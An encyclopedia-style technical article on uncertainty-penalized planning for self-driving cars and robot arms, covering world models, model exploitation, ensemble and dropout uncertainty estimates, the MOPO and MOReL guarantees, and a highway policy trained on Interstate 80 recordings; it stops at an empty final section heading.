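# Uncertainty-penalized planning in autonomous driving and robot manipulation

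## How a planner can be penalized for uncertainty

Uncertainty-penalized planning is a way of choosing actions for robots and self-driving cars. A program predicts where each candidate plan would lead, estimates how reliable that prediction is, and lowers the plan's score where the prediction looks unreliable. This is meant to keep the machine in situations that resemble its training data, where its predictions are most accurate. Engineers have tried it in highway driving, on robot arms that lift objects or pull blocks out of a tower, and on walking robots. It belongs to model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how its surroundings respond to actions. The program then looks for the actions that earn the most reward, a number that measures how well it is doing its task.

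### Planning with a world model

The predictor is a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action. In their survey *World Models* (2026), Zidan, Pan and colleagues write it as a probability distribution, $p_\theta$, over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at time $t$. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, until the predictions match recorded data. The state can be a list of positions and speeds, but in camera-based systems it is usually a latent state, a compressed code that the network computes from the images.

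To look more than one step ahead, the program repeatedly feeds the world model's output back into it. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. The robot-arm planner in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (Feng, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) uses rollouts in a typical way. It draws many random action sequences and rolls each one out. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to an estimate of the reward that would follow after the last step. Then it shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored best and repeats. When the search ends, the arm carries out the first planned action, the camera takes a new picture and planning starts over. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control.

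The search can also take place in advance. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) used rollouts to train a policy, a network that maps a state directly to an action. At test time, the policy drove without further planning. The training data came from cameras above a highway, so the policy could learn without practising in traffic and risking crashes.

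### Model exploitation

Suppose a car is following a van on a road with two lanes in the same direction and a barrier beyond the second lane. The van brakes hard. The car's world model was trained on recordings of thousands of drivers who braked at such a moment and none who swerved at full speed. The model predicts that braking will stop the car behind the van, and the planner gives that plan a score of 6. The model predicts that swerving will move the car 3.5 metres sideways, into the middle of the next lane, and let it drive on without losing time. The planner gives that plan a score of 9 and therefore chooses it. In reality the tyres would lose their grip and the car would hit the barrier, but nothing in the training data corrects the model's prediction.

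Model exploitation is the selection of actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Bad luck plays a small part, but the main cause is that a planner compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which makes it more likely to choose a plan the model overrates than one it underrates. A more thorough search therefore tends to find more overrated plans. A program that learns by acting would try such a plan, observe the result and correct its model, but as Henaff and colleagues point out, the error remains when the data set is fixed.

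In some recorded cases, a learned model's errors made a bad plan look good. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner had to swing a ball into a cup and tried to pass it through the cup's bottom. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden zone. When they rolled out a path into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it. In work by Henaff and colleagues, a policy trained without a penalty had a lower predicted cost than the penalized one (0.05 against 0.13) but never reached the end of the road.

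Better models reduce the problem without removing it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model contains such an inversion unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the inversion may be tiny. Larger inversions become possible as the planner looks further ahead. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the model's probabilities for any next event are off by at most one percentage point, the paper's formula implies that an inversion can reach about 0.8 points when the planner looks about 10 steps ahead, where the total reward is at most 10. At 100 steps, it can reach about 50 points out of 100.

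### Two kinds of uncertainty

A penalty needs a number that rises where the model is likely to be wrong because it lacks data. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from facts that the model cannot observe, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. In the example, uncertainty about the outcome of the swerve is epistemic, since a few hundred recorded swerves would be enough to predict it. Uncertainty about whether the van's driver will brake again in the next second is aleatoric for a car that sees only the back of the van.

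The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the system can measure. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two, notes that measuring additional features can lower aleatoric uncertainty. Here, a radio signal from the van's brake pedal would lower it. Conversely, Khan and Šiljak (2026) conclude in *Nothing to Disagree About* that a quantity a model cannot read from its inputs behaves like noise to that model, even if it could be known in principle.

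The distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, matters in planning. Dense traffic is unpredictable but common in the recordings, so penalizing both kinds of uncertainty would steer the car away from roads that the data cover well. Seo and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated robot arm, which left more tasks unfinished when the uncertainty measure included chance. Researchers don't use the two terms consistently, though. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists several different mathematical quantities published under these names and argues that two concepts are too few for everything researchers want to measure.

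### Measuring disagreement

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of separate models, and measure how much their predictions differ, which is called ensemble disagreement. For example, engineers might train three networks on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The networks learn to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ elsewhere because there is too little data to constrain them.

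Suppose three models predict the car's sideways position after the swerve as 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 metres from its old lane. The mean is 3.5 metres, and the deviations from it are −2, 0 and 2. The average of their squares is the variance, 2.67 square metres, and its square root is the standard deviation, 1.63 metres. For braking, the three models predict −0.1, 0 and 0.1 metres, and the standard deviation is 0.08 metres. The average prediction for the swerve still looks safe, with the car in the middle of the free lane, even though one model predicts that the car will clip the van and another that it will hit the barrier.

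Ensembles can separate uncertainty due to chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to limited knowledge (epistemic). In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), each member predicts a mean and a variance. The predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means across members represents epistemic uncertainty. If each of the three models above predicted a standard deviation of half a metre, the aleatoric variance would be 0.25 square metres, the epistemic variance 2.67 and the total 2.92.

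Dropout sampling needs only one network. The program repeats a prediction several times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and uses the spread of the predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Henaff and colleagues computed the variance of each number in the predicted state this way and added up the variances.

Both estimates measure how much predictions differ from each other, and only indirectly how much they differ from the truth. If all three models had predicted 3.5 metres, the disagreement would have been zero and the car would still have hit the barrier. Khan and Šiljak observed this kind of shared mistake in simulation. When the floor became slippery, disagreement fell while the real error more than doubled.

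### Four ways to use the estimate

Once a program has an uncertainty estimate, it can use it at different points in the decision. Henaff and colleagues built it into the training of the policy, as a cost:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\,C(\hat s_{t+i}) + \lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\,\big]$$

$\psi$ is the policy's weights, and $\hat s_{t+i}$ is the predicted state $i$ steps ahead. $C$ is the driving cost, which grows as the car gets close to other cars or strays over lane markings. $U$ is the spread from dropout sampling, and $\lambda$ sets how much this uncertainty counts. Because the sum runs over a whole rollout, training also discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states several steps later. The trained policy doesn't compute uncertainty on the road, so it is no more cautious in a scene that training didn't cover.

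Feng and colleagues subtract the penalty during planning, from the score of each action sequence:

$$\hat R = \gamma^{h}\big(Q(z_h,a_h)-\lambda u_h\big)+\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{t}\big(R(z_t,a_t)-\lambda u_t\big)$$

$R$ is the predicted reward in latent state $z_t$, $Q$ is the estimated reward from the last step onwards, and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that discounts later steps. The uncertainty $u_t$ is the standard deviation of several networks' estimates of $Q$, so it measures disagreement about how good an action is rather than about where the arm will end up. The penalty applies only during planning, so engineers can change its weight $\lambda$ without retraining.

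The choice of $\lambda$ can change which action the planner picks, as a simplified one-step example shows. With the disagreements computed above, the swerve scores $9 - 1.63\lambda$ and braking scores $6 - 0.08\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the swerve wins, by 7.4 to 5.9. At $\lambda = 3$ braking wins, by 5.8 to 4.1. The order flips at about 1.9, and the recordings don't show whether $\lambda$ should be above or below that value. The known guarantees for penalized rewards assume a penalty at least as large as the model's real error. But a very large $\lambda$ isn't a safe default either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that excessive pessimism makes a system refuse too much and stops it from collecting the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

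Worst-case planning does without $\lambda$. It scores each plan by the least favourable member of an ensemble and picks the plan whose worst score is highest. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, write this as

$$\arg\max_{y}\ \min_{k}\ \log q_k(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is a plan, $x$ the scene, and $q_k$ the likelihood, according to member $k$, that an expert driver would have driven that plan there. Their ensemble therefore models the driver and leaves the traffic's response out, so it is not a world model in the strict sense, but the treatment of uncertainty carries over. In the van example, suppose that a predicted crash scores −10. The swerve then scores −10, 9 and −10 under the three models, braking scores 6 under all of them, and the car brakes. The weakness is that one badly trained member can decide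 everything. Filos and colleagues mention softer rules for that case, which use the lower end of the range of scores instead of the minimum.

A veto works differently from a cost, because no promised reward can buy it off. With a limit of half a metre of disagreement, the swerve is out at any score. Seo and colleagues put such a limit into a safety filter, a module that replaces a proposed action when it predicts that the action leads to failure or to unfamiliar states:

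$$a=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(z')>\delta\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{if } V(z')\le\delta\end{cases}$$

The filter predicts the state $z'$ that the proposed action $\pi_{\text{task}}$ would produce. $V$ measures how close the robot would come to failure from $z'$ even if it acted as safely as possible, and $\delta$ is a small margin. Any predicted step whose uncertainty $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ counts as a failure, just like a toppled tower. The filter can therefore intervene before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, while the robot can still return to safety. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ using recordings held back from training, choosing a level that familiar movements rarely exceed. The procedure's statistical guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not ensure that the filter will detect unfamiliar states.

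### What the tests count

The collision rate is the share of test runs that end in a collision. Task success is the share that reach the goal without a failure on the way. For Henaff and colleagues, that meant reaching the end of the road segment without hitting a car or leaving the road. Failure to finish covers runs that time out before they either succeed or fail. It needs its own column because a heavy uncertainty penalty encourages a car to stop and stay stopped, which can give it a very low collision rate.

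An off-distribution excursion is a departure into states or actions unlike those in the training data. This is the outcome the penalty targets most directly and the hardest to measure, since no instrument shows directly how unlike the data a state is. Researchers usually use the model's own uncertainty instead, either averaging it over a run or counting the steps on which it passes a threshold. But a penalized planner minimizes that same number, so it isn't a fully independent test of the method. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty lowered both epistemic uncertainty and predicted task reward for a simulated four-legged robot. This confirms that the optimizer worked, but not that the robot's predictions became more accurate.

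The uncertainty estimate may also be the wrong size or measure the wrong thing. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) re-tested an ensemble for a four-legged robot and found that disagreement among its models ranked errors correctly but understated them, even one step ahead. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a navigation case in which model uncertainty was high in open space with nothing to hit, while signals computed from laser range measurements rose near the boundaries. Comparing the model's predictions with what the sensors later recorded is a somewhat more independent check, and Seo and colleagues report this error alongside their success rates. Collisions and toppled towers are better still, because an observer can count them without using the model.

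### How little a few trials establish

Trials on physical robots are slow, and many studies run fewer than 20 per condition. In one of Feng and colleagues' real-robot tasks, picking up an object, the penalized method succeeded 50% of the time after 20 practice attempts, compared with 28% for the other method. The table gives these figures as the "mean of 18 trials and 2 seeds", where a seed is one independent training run. If that means 18 trials in total, the penalized method succeeded 9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 74%, and the comparison method 5 times, with an interval of about 10% to 53%. The two methods could then easily be equally good. If it means 18 trials per seed, the penalized method's interval is still about 33% to 67%.

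These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. The common approximation, adding and subtracting two standard errors, is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it can suggest certainty after a handful of perfect runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that twenty successes in twenty trials are still compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. It also calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 356 independent trials per method. Trials that share one table, one operator and one afternoon tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not fully independent.

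*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, repeats a warning that many papers in the field may be "measuring statistical noise". It also describes a way to avoid hundreds of extra runs by grading how far each attempt got instead of recording only success or failure. In one case, this cut the number of trials needed to establish a difference from 80 to 18. Running many trials is easier in a simulator. Seo and colleagues tested their filter from 1,000 random starting positions in one simulated task, enough to estimate its success rate in that simulator to within about three percentage points.

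## What the mathematics promises

A mathematical guarantee could make up for some of this shortage of trials, because it also covers situations that nobody has tested. The best-known guarantee for penalized rewards comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization. "Offline" means that the program learns from a fixed data set and cannot try anything out. If the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the model's errors can do, a policy's penalized score never exceeds the average reward it would really earn, so maximizing the score maximizes a guaranteed minimum for that average.

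### The penalized reward

MOPO replaces the reward $r$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the world model's error. The theorem holds only if $u$ is never too small:

$$d\big(\hat T(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big)\le u(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

$T$ is the real probability distribution over next states, $\hat T$ is the model's version of it, and $d$ is a distance between the two. One choice for $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the chance of a skid is 2% under the model and 12% in reality, $d$ is at least 0.10, so $u$ must be at least 0.10 too. The condition covers every state and action, including those nobody recorded.

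The theorem also sets $\lambda$ to $\gamma c$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $c$ is the most discounted reward obtainable from any state. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, $c$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99. A model error of one percentage point then carries a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward for a step.

Under these conditions, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

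$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde\eta(\pi)$$

where $\eta(\pi)$ is the policy's real average total reward and $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ is the penalized total that the model predicts for it.

### Why the bound holds

A run can follow the model for its first $j$ steps and the real world afterwards. Raising $j$ from zero to the length of the run replaces the real transitions with modeled ones, one at a time. The gap between predicted and real reward is therefore the sum of the changes in reward from these replacements.

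Each difference is between two averages of the real future reward, one over the next states the model predicts and the other over the next states that actually occur. Nobody can compute this difference, because the real future reward is unknown, but it has an upper limit. If future reward lies between 0 and 10, moving 10% of the probability from a future worth 10 to one worth 0 lowers the average by 1. In general, the change is at most $c$ times $d$, and therefore at most $c$ times $u$, since $u$ is at least as large as $d$. Adding these $c$ times $u$ limits along the predicted path, with the discount, gives exactly the total penalty. The model can overrate a policy by at most this total, so subtracting it from the model's estimate gives a lower bound on the policy's real total reward.

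A second result concerns $\hat\pi$, the policy with the highest penalized score:

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

Here $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the error estimate summed along the path that the model predicts for $\pi$. The real reward of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as its penalized score, which is at least as high as that of any other policy. Another policy's penalized score can be lower than its real reward by up to twice its penalty, because the planner subtracts the penalty and the model may also have underestimated the reward by as much as the penalty. For the drivers who produced the recordings, $\epsilon_u$ should be small, so the learned policy should do about as well as they did or better. With a perfect model and $u=0$, the learned policy would be the best possible.

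### A choice between two routes

Suppose a delivery car can reach a depot by a main road that the recordings cover well or by a shortcut they barely cover. Each route takes four steps, a trip earns between 0 and 10 in total, and discounting is negligible, so the theorem sets $\lambda$ to 10. The model predicts a total of 6 for the main road, with $u=0.01$ at each step, and 9 for the shortcut, with $u=0.10$ at each step. The scores are $6-0.04\lambda$ and $9-0.40\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 3/0.36$, or about 8.3.

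| $\lambda$ | Main road | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 5.8 | 7.0 | Shortcut |
| 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Tie |
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.0 | Main road |

At $\lambda=5$ the car takes the shortcut, which scores 7.0, but the real average could be as low as 5.0. At $\lambda=10$ the car takes the main road and can count on an average of at least 5.6. If the shortcut really is worth 9, though, the car gives up about three points per trip by taking the main road.

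Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, studied this drawback in a game with two levers. The recordings covered only one lever, which paid out half the time, and ensemble disagreement was about ten times larger for the other. With a large enough $\lambda$, the program always pulled the familiar lever, even when the unfamiliar one paid out more often. A program without a penalty tried the unfamiliar lever briefly and then kept to the better one, losing a little when the unfamiliar lever turned out worse. This is a good argument against heavy penalties where a bad trial does little harm, but on a road a bad trial can be a crash.

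### MOReL's halt state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), an alternative developed at the same time, sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most a chosen limit, $\alpha$. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it jumps to an artificial state called HALT, stays there and collects a large negative reward at every step. HALT exists only in the model's predictions, so a real robot that strays into unfamiliar states keeps moving.

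No program can check that guarantee without knowing the real world's dynamics. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks, measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions, and called a state-action pair unknown when this distance passed a hand-tuned threshold. In the route example, a threshold of 0.05 would end every predicted trip on the shortcut at its first step, regardless of any later reward. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets a policy cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar states.

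MOReL has its own theorem. Leaving aside errors about where a run starts, a policy's score in the pessimistic model exceeds its real average reward by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, positive or negative. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $\alpha$ is 19,800. An error limit of one percentage point would therefore allow an overstatement of 198 points on a scale that runs from −100 to 100, which is hardly a guarantee at all. Keeping the overstatement below two points takes a limit of about a hundredth of a percentage point.

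The method did far better in experiments than this worst case suggests. On simulated walking and running, the score in the pessimistic model never rose much above the real score. Training with the halt state stayed stable, while training without it worked well at first, but performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement on three of the four simulated bodies.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends rollouts the same way, but gives zero reward afterwards instead of a large negative one. This deters a planner from ending the rollout only if continuing has a positive expected return. In a driving task with only penalties, ending the rollout would look better than continuing.

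### MOPO's ablation

Yu and colleagues tested how much the penalty matters with an ablation, removing or swapping one component at a time, on four simulated locomotion tasks. In two, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a walking figure had to move forward, as they had in the recordings. In the other two, the half-cheetah had to jump and a four-legged "ant" had to run at a 30-degree angle, although the recordings came from programs that had learned to run straight ahead. The table shows the average total reward over six training runs and the spread between runs.

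| Penalty | Half-cheetah, running | Walker, walking | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Learned variance | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

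Learned variance, the version that Yu and colleagues adopted, is the largest uncertainty that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output. The true model error is the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, which only a simulator can supply.

The penalty made no difference to the average reward for running, though it made the results more consistent. For walking, the gain of about 500 points is no larger than the spread between runs. The large effects are in the two tasks that required new behaviour, but the jumping result without a penalty varied so widely that the size of that gain is uncertain. MBPO, an older algorithm that Yu and colleagues describe as essentially MOPO without the penalty, scored 2,971 on the jumping task. The effect is clearest for the ant, where MBPO also failed, scoring 14.

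Penalizing the true error should come closest to what the theorem requires, yet it improved running by only 9% and did slightly worse than learned variance on jumping. The penalty also couldn't replace missing data. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees instead of 30, its average reward fell to 841, and at 90 degrees the reward was negative.

### From the theorem to the working program

Yu and colleagues write that their practical estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". It mostly measures how random each network predicts the outcome to be, so a wrong prediction made with high confidence may receive almost no penalty. They also set $\lambda$ by hand. On the standard benchmark tasks, they tried several values, mostly 1 and 5, and reported the best final result for each task. This is easy in a simulator, but on a road each value would need its own test drives. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021),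 in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find a "breakdown between theory and practice" in both MOPO and MOReL. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe the assumed error bound as an oracle and report that learned variance predicted the real error poorly on the jumping and angled-running tasks.

The theorem also assumes that rollouts run to the end of the task, but MOPO's benchmark rollouts lasted one or five steps. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of short rollouts by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, which reduced both the error and the penalty to zero. Under the theorem, full-length rollouts would then produce the best possible policy. With short rollouts, on a scale where an expert scores 100, the score fell from 115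 to 8 on one walking task and from 107 to 17 on one hopping task. The half-cheetah scores mostly held up.

Sims and colleagues traced the collapse to states that a short rollout can reach only at its last step. Training uses estimates of the future reward from these states but never corrects them, so the policy drifts towards the states whose future reward is most overestimated. These states tend to lie far from the recordings, where an uncertainty penalty is also high, so the penalty hides the problem. Part of the benefit in MOPO's ablation may therefore come from repairing this flaw in training. However, the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and Sims and colleagues expect model error to matter more on other tasks.

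### Crashes and camera images

The theorem bounds average reward, so even a perfect error estimate would not determine the chance of a crash. In the route example, a car could meet the floor of 5.6 by earning 5.6 on every trip, or by earning 10 on 56% of its trips and crashing, which earns nothing, on the other 44%. Engineers could apply the same argument to crashes directly, with a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The real crash probability on the main road would then be at most the predicted probability plus 0.04. Even if the model predicted no crashes, the bound would still allow one crash in 25 trips.

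Nobody has shown that a practical estimator meets MOPO's condition for driving or for camera-based manipulation, though proofs exist for simpler cases. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) relies on a similar condition, which holds with high probability if the real dynamics belong to a known family of functions and are not too complex. For neural networks, the paper refers only to a method for recalibrating one-step predictions. Robots that work from images often have to learn the reward as well. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to that case, but it also assumes a limit on the reward model's error. At $\gamma=0.99$, each 0.01 of reward error lowers the guaranteed minimum return by one point.

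Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) come closest for camera-based manipulation in *Pixels to Proofs*. They use conformal prediction, which means they hold some recorded transitions back from training, measure the model's prediction errors on them, and set a bound wide enough to cover nearly all of those errors. The planner then surrounds its predicted path with a tube of all the states that errors within the bound could lead to, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. In a simulated task, two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle from 35 random starting positions. They avoided the obstacle in every run with the error bound, in 69% to 78% of runs when the planner accounted for the obstacle but ignored model error, and in 54% when it ignored both. A perfect record in 35 runs is still compatible with a true avoidance rate of about 90%. The added caution also meant that the arms reached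 the goal in 89% of runs with the bound, compared with all runs when the planner ignored the obstacle.

This bound holds with a chosen probability, whereas MOPO needs one that holds for every state and action. This bound also assumes that errors during operation follow the same pattern as errors in the held-back data. Model exploitation can undermine that assumption. Nath and colleagues reduce the risk by confining the tube to states that resemble the held-back data. On real arms and a real rope, they used the planner without the error bound.

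## A highway driving policy trained in a learned traffic model

Nobody has derived a comparable error bound for dense traffic, so the case for an uncertainty penalty there depends on experiments. Henaff and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training driving policies with and without it inside a world model learned from traffic recordings. They call the penalized method MPUR, for model-predictive policy with uncertainty regularization. The car reached the end of the road in about 70% of test episodes with the penalty and in none without it.

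### Forty-five minutes of Interstate 80

The recordings show one stretch of highway in Emeryville, California. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on a 30-storey building filmed 503 metres of the eastbound road, with six lanes and an on-ramp, on 13 April 2005. Software located every vehicle ten times a second. The data cover three 15-minute periods between 4:00 and 5:30 in the afternoon, as traffic built to full congestion. Henaff and colleagues extracted 5,596 car trajectories, or about two million time steps. They used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

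The roughly 560 test cars therefore drove on the same road and on the same afternoon as the training cars. A car in the test thus reaches unfamiliar states mainly through its own driving, for example by drifting across a lane marking at an odd angle.

The cameras did not record how drivers used their pedals or steering wheels, so Henaff and colleagues worked out the drivers' actions from the cars' positions. The difference between two consecutive speeds gives the acceleration or braking. The sideways change in velocity, divided by the speed, gives the change in direction.

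Each state combines the car's position and velocity with a simple computer-drawn image of the road from above, 117 by 24 pixels. The red channel shows the lane markings, the green channel shows neighbouring cars as rectangles, and the blue channel shows the car itself, always at the centre. *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (Sobal, Canziani and colleagues, 2022) gives the area shown as 72.2 by 14.8 metres, which is four lanes wide and reaches about 36 metres ahead of and behind the car.

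The driving cost comes from the same image. To compute the proximity cost, the program lays a mask over the car, one lane wide and longer at higher speeds, and takes the highest value where the mask overlaps a neighbour. The lane cost measures the overlap with lane markings in a similar way. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the total is

$$C = C_{\text{proximity}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lane}}$$

An image without cars or lane markings therefore costs nothing, which turned out to matter.

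### A model with more than one future

The world model predicts the next state from an action and the last 20 states, which cover two seconds. Henaff and colleagues built two versions. The deterministic version makes a single prediction. If a neighbouring car might brake or change lanes, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blend of both, so the predicted images blur as the rollout goes on.

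The stochastic version has an extra input, the latent variable $z_t$. This is a short list of numbers that stands for whatever the past doesn't reveal, such as whether the driver ahead is about to brake. During training, an encoder network receives the real next state and supplies a suitable $z_t$. Training minimizes

$$\|s_{t+1}-f_\theta(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)\|^2+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid s_{1:t},s_{t+1})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

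The left-hand term is the error of the prediction $f_\theta$. The right-hand term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the encoder's distribution $q_\phi$ is from a fixed bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$. Keeping the two distributions close lets the model later run without the encoder, using random draws from $p(z)$. Each sequence of draws produces a different future, and the images stay sharp for 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

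But the encoder also leaked information about the car's turns. Because the image is centred on the car, even a slight turn to the left shifts everything else to the right, which changes many pixels. Canziani explains in the course notes *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)* that the encoder could pass this shift to the model through $z_t$, so the model didn't need the action much to predict it. When the model received the latent variables from a real turn with unrelated actions, the predicted view turned anyway. A policy can't learn to steer in a model where steering has so little effect.

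Henaff and colleagues fixed this with z-dropout. At randomly chosen training steps, the model receives a $z_t$ drawn from $p(z)$ instead of one from the encoder. This sample contains no information about the next state, so the model has to predict the turn from the action. In a comparison in the paper's appendix, z-dropout raised the trained policy's success rate from 63.6% to 72.1%.

The same appendix tests policies trained with latent variables supplied by the encoder. Success fell to 30.8% with z-dropout and to 19.2% without it. All of these policies had the uncertainty penalty, but it did not protect them from a model that misjudged the effect of steering. Such mistakes come from the training method rather than a shortage of data, and there is no reason to expect disagreement to reveal them.

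### The uncertainty cost

MPUR estimates epistemic uncertainty by dropout sampling. Each of the $K$ dropout masks switches off a random 10% or so of the network's units, and the summed variance is

$$U(\hat s_{t+1})=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}\big(\{f_{\theta_k}(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)_j\}_{k=1}^{K}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of outputs, which are 8,424 colour values in the image and four numbers for position and velocity. The released training script, *train MPUR*, sets the number of models to 10, which appears to mean ten masks.

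All the masks receive the same $z_t$, which keeps the unpredictability of other drivers out of the estimate. The total spread of the predictions splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{cov}(\hat s)=\operatorname{cov}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\hat s\mid\theta]\big)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{cov}_z(\hat s\mid\theta)\big]$$

The left term is the epistemic part, which measures how much the average prediction changes from mask to mask. The right term is the aleatoric part, which measures how much predictions change with $z$. MPUR penalizes only the epistemic part, using a single draw of $z$ instead of averaging over all draws.

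Even for ordinary driving, the spread changes with the length of the rollout. Henaff and colleagues therefore measured its mean $\mu_U^t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_U^t$ on the training data for every rollout length $t$, and replaced the raw value with

$$U \leftarrow \left[\frac{U-\mu_U^t}{\sigma_U^t}\right]_+$$

where the plus sign turns negative values into zero. Suppose that five steps ahead the spread has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A predicted state with a spread of 1.8 costs nothing, while a spread of 3.0 gives $U=2$. Henaff and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$, so this adds 1.0 to the cost, almost as much as the worst possible driving cost for one step, 1.2. Within the normal range of uncertainty, the driving cost mostly decides what the policy does. Well outside that range, the penalty takes over.

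### How gradients reach the policy

Each round of training starts from a recorded sequence of 20 states. The policy outputs a mean and a spread for acceleration and steering, and the program draws an action from that distribution. The program adds up the driving cost and the penalty over a rollout of $T$ steps to get a total, $J$. It then works backwards through the whole calculation with the chain rule to compute how a small change in each policy weight would change $J$. The world model's weights stay fixed.

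For an action $a_j$, the gradient collects effects from every later step:

$$\frac{dJ}{da_j}=\sum_{i=j}^{T}\frac{d}{da_j}\big[C(\hat s_i)+\lambda\,U(\hat s_i)\big]$$

This works because the variance across masks is a smooth function of the action. Suppose three masks predict that swerving past the braking van at full steering moves the car sideways by 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 metres, and proportionally less at a fraction $a$ of full steering. The variance is then $2.67a^2$ square metres, and its slope at full steering is 5.33. Steering 1% less lowers the variance by about 0.05 square metres, so the gradient pushes the policy towards a gentler swerve.

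The proximity mask is longer at higher speeds, so a policy could lower its predicted cost by slowing down. Henaff and colleagues found that it could slow excessively and speed up only when another car came close, so they blocked the gradient through the mask's dependence on speed. The flaw was in the hand-written cost rather than in the world model. An uncertainty penalty would not have corrected it, because the training data includes slow driving in congested traffic.

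Training the policy in advance lets it choose actions quickly while driving. Sobal and colleagues measured 1.2 milliseconds per step for a trained policy. A planner that optimized its actions at every step took more than a second, even without the uncertainty cost, which they had left out because it made each iteration "impractically slow".

### Results in replayed traffic

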